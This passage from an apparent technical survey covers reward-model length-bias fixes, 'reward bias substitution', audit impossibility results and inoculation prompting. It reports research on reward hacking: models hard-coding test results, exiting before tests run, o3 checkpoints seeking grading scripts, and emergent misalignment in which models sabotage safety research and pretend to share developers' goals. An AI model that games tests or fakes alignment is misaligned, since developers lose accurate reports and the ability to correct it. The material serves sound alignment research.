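*ODIN* (2024) decorrelates the reward from length by giving the reward model two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The designer then discards the first. The remaining output had almost no correlation with length, and policies trained on it scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Two later attempts to reproduce this benefit were less successful. Bu and colleagues found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues measured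 a win rate of 12% for their ODIN policy and 19% for the ordinary one. The model they started from had a win rate of 17%, so something may have gone wrong in the ODIN training.

Efforts to remove length bias can also create a bias against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. The correct answers averaged 171 words, or 477 after padding. An older model scored the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, did so less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

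The remedy edits the reward model's internal activations, which are lists of numbers written here as a vector h. It averages the activations over padded answers and over concise ones, then scales the difference between the two averages to a unit vector p, the "length direction". Replacing h with h − (p·h)p removes the component of h along p. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

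Fein and colleagues also found a bias against hedging. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Hedging also makes answers longer, so this bias interacts with length bias.

### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues tested how penalising length affects other biases. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, with a KL weight of 0.02. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each.

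They tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open-ended questions (TriviaQA). On TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
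| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and judged by the multiple-choice score alone, it would have seemed harmless. But at λ = 8 the model was more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty had no such effect. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, showed no clear trend (last row).

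Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their explanation, the penalty discouraged hedging, and the policy then exploited the reward model's preference for confident answers. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in these outputs, and they did not count refusals. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but only 4 of the extra 19 points came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower accuracy, which could have another cause.

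The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers capped them at 256. This left little length exploitation to remove, so the experiment mainly shows the side effects of a strong penalty.

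Miao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with three other language models and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the models became too ready to refuse requests. The researchers did not measure whether the models refused more often than they would have without the penalty.

The Qwen3-8B result is evidence to the contrary, since that model's chat score rose while the average length of its responses stayed almost constant. But neither measure would reveal overconfidence, and MMLU didn't reveal it in this experiment either.

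### Why a second bias can grow

For example, let φ₁ be an answer's length and φ₂ its confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Neither feature makes an answer better. Suppose their correlation under the reference policy is −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward is c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂, with c₁ = c₂ = 1 and β = 1.

1. If the features are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the reference density is proportional to exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).
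2. The KL formula multiplies this density by exp((c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂)/β).
3. Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance, whose mean has moved from 0 to Σc/β.

With these numbers, the shifts are

length: c₁ − 0.5c₂  confidence: c₂ − 0.5c₁

When both weights are 1, each feature shifts by 0.5. Setting the length weight c₁ to 0 changes the length shift to −0.5 and the confidence shift to 1. Confidence increases more, even though its weight is unchanged, because the reward for length had been encouraging hedging. The policy is equally far from the reference in both cases, with a KL divergence of 0.5.

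In general, removing the weight c₁ changes the second feature by −ρc₁/β, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. If ρ were +0.5, the confidence shift would fall from 1.5 to 1, so fixing one bias would also reduce the other.

The sign of the correlation is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed for length and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might encourage sycophancy. But Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other, which suggests that reducing one could also reduce the other.

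### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing the optimised policies before and after it. They check how the average true reward changed and whether any other *spurious* feature changed. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
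|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, taking TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward. Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or because it removed something that did indicate quality.

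The class of outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. In a simulation where the reward contained a squared length term, the estimated weight on length depended on where the data lay, as the estimate did for O'Hagan's machine. Moving the data's average length by 1.5 standard deviations changed the estimate from 1.0 to −1.4 and the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

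### What a fixed audit can't show

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, called the *audit distribution*. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer.

The proof uses a reward φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, where φ₃ is true quality and the other two features are spurious. The fix removes φ₁. In the audit data the three features are uncorrelated. The proof then considers four reference policies that differ only in how φ₁ correlates with the other two features. At β = 1, the results are:

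| Correlation of φ₁ with φ₂ | Correlation of φ₁ with quality | Change in φ₂ | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the reward and the correction are identical in all four rows, so every audit score is identical too.

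In the two middle rows, the second bias shrinks from 1.5 to 1, but the definition counts any change as substitution. The theorem doesn't depend on the bias shrinking, because changing the correlation in those rows from 0.5 to −0.5 would make the second bias grow from 0.5 to 1 and leave the audit scores unchanged.

The proof assumes that training reaches the KL-regularised optimum and that rewards are bounded, which holds here because the Gaussians are cut off far from the centre. It also assumes that no feature is a combination of the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. The Gaussian features and linear rewards only make the example easy to calculate.

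The most important condition is that the audit answers don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and β is known, an auditor can estimate what the optimised policy will do by weighting each answer by exp(R/β). In the two-feature example, the average of reward times confidence over the reference policy's answers is 0.5 before the fix and 1 after it, which matches the shifts exactly. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

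The theorem makes intuitive sense, because a score that ignores the reference policy can't reveal an outcome that depends on it. It rules out a guarantee, but audit scores can still be informative. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard audit had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

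Ranking scores also don't detect changes in the reward's scale, which affect the policy in the same way as changing β. A correction can accidentally change the scale.

### Testing the optimised policy

A second theorem shows that a tester can identify the outcome by measuring the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature on the optimised policies' outputs, before and after the fix. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but the measurements are hard to get. The tester needs a complete list of spurious features and a trustworthy measure of quality on new outputs, and human ratings may contain the same errors as the reward model.

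Lamparth and colleagues recommend several practical tests:

- Optimise against the corrected reward, with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs, along with quality.
- Repeat this with at least two reference policies from different model families.
- Report the standard deviation of the reward scores before and after the correction, to reveal a change of scale.
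- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong.
- Estimate the correction from at least two kinds of audit data, such as human and AI judgements, and see whether the outcome changes.

They used roughly this method to retest two published fixes, the smooth curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and the activation method of Fein and colleagues. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest.

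On general instructions, subtracting the curve cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all prompts. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and the average correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116 in absolute value.

Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. The reward has no length bias within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the reward removes the correlation between length and score across the four answers, but it makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.8 lower than the shorter one.

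The table shows the correlation within prompts, and how often the corrected model's choice beat the original model's choice after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Original correlation | Curve: correlation | Curve: win rate | Activations: correlation | Activations: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
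| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

Each method made results worse for at least one reward model. The activation method did better overall, but two of its developers, Fein and Lamparth, also led the retest. The researchers also did not tune the curve method for each reward model. Even the correlation within prompts predicts quality poorly. The curve method gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest bias in the table but still improved its choices. The activation method nearly eliminated the AllenAI model's bias but gave the worst win rate.

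These tests show that a fix can pass its audit and then fail under optimisation. They didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, and they don't show that another bias replaced the one being fixed.

### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes only from the retests above. Another twelve, including *ODIN* and the work on ensembles by Eisenstein and colleagues, reported better quality after optimisation but did not measure enough other biases to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the fix's effect on the quality of a policy's outputs.

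None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's outputs. The survey therefore shows that researchers rarely look for substitution, and leaves open how often it happens. A method that trained the reward model on artificially altered answers increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, one of the few side effects that anyone measured.

### Fixing several biases at once

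Removing several biases together corrects only those biases, and can make a remaining one worse. Suppose three biases each have a weight of 1, β is 1, and every pair has a correlation of −0.3. The third bias shifts by 0.4 when all three are in the reward, by 0.7 after the first is removed, and by 1 after the first two are removed. Removing all three would stop the shift, but the designer has to know about all three. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that a successful test can certify only that no substitution occurred among the biases it measured.

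The argument also applies in part to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A DPO policy has an implicit reward, β·log(π/π₀), and the impossibility theorem applies to corrections of that reward if the audit score stays the same when a constant is added to the reward of every answer to a prompt. Most fixes for length bias in DPO change the training loss rather than correcting the implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues do not prove a separate impossibility result for these fixes, but comparing the policies before and after such a fix still identifies the outcome.

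Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO loss. In one summarisation setting, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. These figures come from single training runs. Because the researchers did not measure other biases, the cause could be either overcorrection or substitution.

In a clearer precedent from image classification, Li and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier to stop using one known shortcut made it rely more on another that nobody had labelled.

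## Can a model learn from a flawed signal without learning the flaw?

Removing one bias from a reward can fail because the policy starts exploiting another. Some researchers instead leave the signal uncorrected and change the instructions the model receives during training. In *inoculation prompting*, the training prompt asks for the flawed behaviour. The developer removes that request at deployment, hoping the model won't show the behaviour without it.

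Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, introduced the method in October 2025. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to reproduce example answers:

1. Start with prompts and answers, where the answers show both a useful skill and a flaw.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the flaw, and leave the answers unchanged.
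3. Fine-tune the model on the altered pairs.
4. Use the model with ordinary prompts.

### Flawed datasets

Wichers and colleagues tried this on four datasets:

| Model | Useful skill | Flaw in the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Writing Python | Hard-coding the result that the visible test expects |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | Always giving 3 or 4 if the review mentions ambiance, and 2 or less otherwise |
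| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Praising and agreeing with the user, who is always right in the training data |
| Qwen-2-7B | Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Being rude |

In the Python experiment, every training answer was hard-coded. Even so, the model solved more problems after training with two of the four inoculation prompts than it had before, probably because the answers still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, did much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts doesn't alone explain the result.

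On restaurant reviews where the ambiance rule was reversed, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the flaw. On Reddit, four of the five prompts reduced harassment more than adding a safety instruction at test time did. Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced sycophancy, but small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

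Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

### Why the prompt reduces learning

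Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the flaw less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Fine-tuning raises the score of each word in a training answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives the word. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises a Spanish word's probability from 1% to 95%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

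Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the overall effect on a trait:

change without the prompt = k · (T* − T_prompt)

T* is the trait level that the training signal rewards, and T_prompt is the level the untrained model shows when given the prompt. The factor k is the fraction of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose a model hard-codes 10% of its programs under ordinary prompts and 70% when asked to, and every training answer is hard-coded. Training without the request would raise the rate under ordinary prompts to 100%. Training with the request raises the rate under the request by only 30 points, from 70% to 100%. If k is the fraction of that increase that carries over to ordinary prompts, the rate under ordinary prompts rises to 40% when k is 1 and to 25% when k is 0.5.

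But a small k also blocks the useful skill. If the model writes valid code 20% of the time with either prompt and 80% of the training answers are valid, its rate under ordinary prompts rises to 80% at k = 1 but only to 50% at k = 0.5. At k = 0 it learns neither the flaw nor the skill. The best inoculation prompt therefore makes the model show the flaw fully before training, doesn't change the skill, and lets learning carry over to ordinary prompts.

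In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for eight traits, such as brevity and optimism. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity removed almost all of the learned brevity and kept nearly all of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic already. Correlated traits cause the same problem when a designer penalises length.

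The formula suggests choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the flaw before training. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it inoculated the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, no prompt made the Qwen-2 model hard-code anything before fine-tuning, yet inoculation still worked. That model had not learned to follow instructions, so it may have learned what the request meant during fine-tuning.

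Tan and colleagues tested more directly whether a prompt's meaning matters. They first taught a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the fine-tuning prompts suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

A rival explanation is that the model learns to show the flaw only when the training prompt is present. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports Riché and Warncke's finding that any fixed training prompt produces part of the effect. But unrelated instructions work poorly, so this can't be the whole explanation. Both mechanisms reduce the flaw under ordinary prompts, but if the model has only tied the flaw to the training prompt, the flaw can still return.

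### Reward hacking in production training

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, so a prompt that invites exploitation also leads to more of it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using two prompts. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on them as if it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. Fewer of the answers contain exploits, so the flawed reward reinforces fewer of them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this method, called *recontextualisation*, teaches the model to resist misbehaviour even when its instructions allow it. The drawback is that the answers come from a different distribution than the one the update changes.

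Anthropic used a single prompt for both steps in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on real coding environments with known loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' goals. This spread of a narrow bad habit to unrelated behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

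Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable reduced this spread by 75% to 90%, although the model kept exploiting them. The proposed explanation is that models have learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad intentions, so a model that cheats with permission is less likely to take on the character of a cheater.

The flaw can therefore survive a successful inoculation. Tan and colleagues also saw this when they fine-tuned models on insecure code with the system prompt (standing instructions) "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the models showed much less general malice, which the prompt had accounted for, but they still wrote insecure code.

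Other remedies in the Anthropic study worked less well. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Adding the permissive prompt to finished episodes and then fine-tuning on them also failed to prevent the misbehaviour from spreading. Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

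### Replications

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the system prompt hinted at two exploits: stopping the program before the tests ran, and hard-coding the expected results. Models that learned to exploit the tests did so almost 100% of the time by the end. Each of their runs averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across ten measures of misbehaviour. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that never learned to exploit anything.

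Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no intervention, so a developer who had checked only the model's stated opinions would have wrongly thought that the documents had worked. Similar documents did create a new association between reward hacking and a particular style of ethical reasoning. Jose and Stastny conclude that overriding an existing association is harder, at least with this amount of training on this model.

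Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues attempted a replication and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. If exploitation hardly spreads to other behaviour in a model, an inoculation prompt can do little to reduce that spread.

Evidence on the exploitation itself is also mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in an arithmetic task nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never once the prompt was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found much weaker protection on coding tasks. Inoculated models cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the test's system prompt, with uncertainties of 10 to 17 percentage points. Models trained without any remedy cheated 49.8% of the time under the training prompt.

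### How far the prompt resembles a nuisance parameter

An inoculation prompt looks like the nuisance parameter that a parameterised classifier takes as an input. It acts as a switch that the developer sets to "flawed" during training and turns off afterwards.

The classifier trains on many values of the parameter, whereas an inoculated model may train only with the inoculation prompt present. A model that always cheats and a model that cheats only under that prompt fit such data equally well. The loss doesn't favour the second, so the developer relies on how the network generalises. The inoculated model must also keep the useful skill but not the flaw when the prompt is removed, a requirement the classifier doesn't have.

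A prompt isn't a point on a scale either, and a network may treat two prompts as similar even if they mean opposite things. The network might also exploit flaws without the prompt. Checkpoints from the o3 run searched for their grading script without being told to, and a model that recognises a flawed checker from the task itself could exploit it in ordinary use.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is closer to the classifier. It labels training examples with the kind of evaluation that produced the feedback, so the model can learn how behaviour should change between weaker and stronger evaluations. Its two experiments are deliberately small. Asking the model for behaviour under a stronger evaluation than any in training would still require it to extrapolate.

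### When the behaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues looked for prompts that would bring back an inoculated behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which they kept in their tests. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

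Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the Hitler persona, up to 90% of the time in some runs, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that one revived it.

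Fine-tuning on fixed answers is an unfavourable test, because production reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and includes its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. They restored the inoculation prompt and counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
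|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which they kept | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also stopped it from misbehaving under merely similar prompts, but the same change did not help Qwen3-32B. Reasoning accounts for only part of DeepSeek's improvement, most of which appeared even with the reasoning removed. These experiments only imitate parts of reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet searched as thoroughly for triggers in a model trained with actual reinforcement learning.

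A developer can't test every prompt, but the model's internal activations may help to find those that bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared activations just before the model answered. Prompts that produced activations similar to those during inoculated training were more likely to bring the behaviour back, and this similarity predicted the triggers better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

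Another remedy is to train on some clean examples with ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) did this with 5% of the data. On average across six datasets, this reduced leakage of the unwanted trait and preserved more of the wanted one. Varying the ordinary prompts reduced leakage further, but in one dataset, using a single standard prompt made leakage worse. The method also needs someone who can tell which examples are clean. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) offers an alternative that leaves fewer surprising triggers for the unwanted trait, but prompts that openly request the trait can still produce it.

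### Costs and requirements

Frequent exploitation during training limits what the model learns, even if the exploitation stops afterwards, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer passes. With the "python" loophole, an inoculation prompt might keep the magic word out of ordinary use, but it can't supply information that the reward lacks, so the model would still not have learned to add decimals.

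In fine-tuning, the measured reductions in performance from inoculation are mostly small. Wichers and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy on greatest common divisors with most of the successful prompts. Applying inoculation to data without the flaw did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks, though it made the Reddit model worse at following instructions. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn to write in capital letters less strongly, but this did not happen with Qwen.

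Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked became more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, also became more likely to follow other harmful instructions. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection, perhaps because the model lost its original understanding of the prompt.

The designer also has to know the flaw well enough to describe it. One sentence may be enough to describe a loophole in a checker. For a more complex trait, Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, found only one prompt that eventually worked, and much of it came from the prompt that had generated the training data. Jose concludes that inoculation may work no better than other changes to the training signal when the designer has only a general idea of what to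 prevent.
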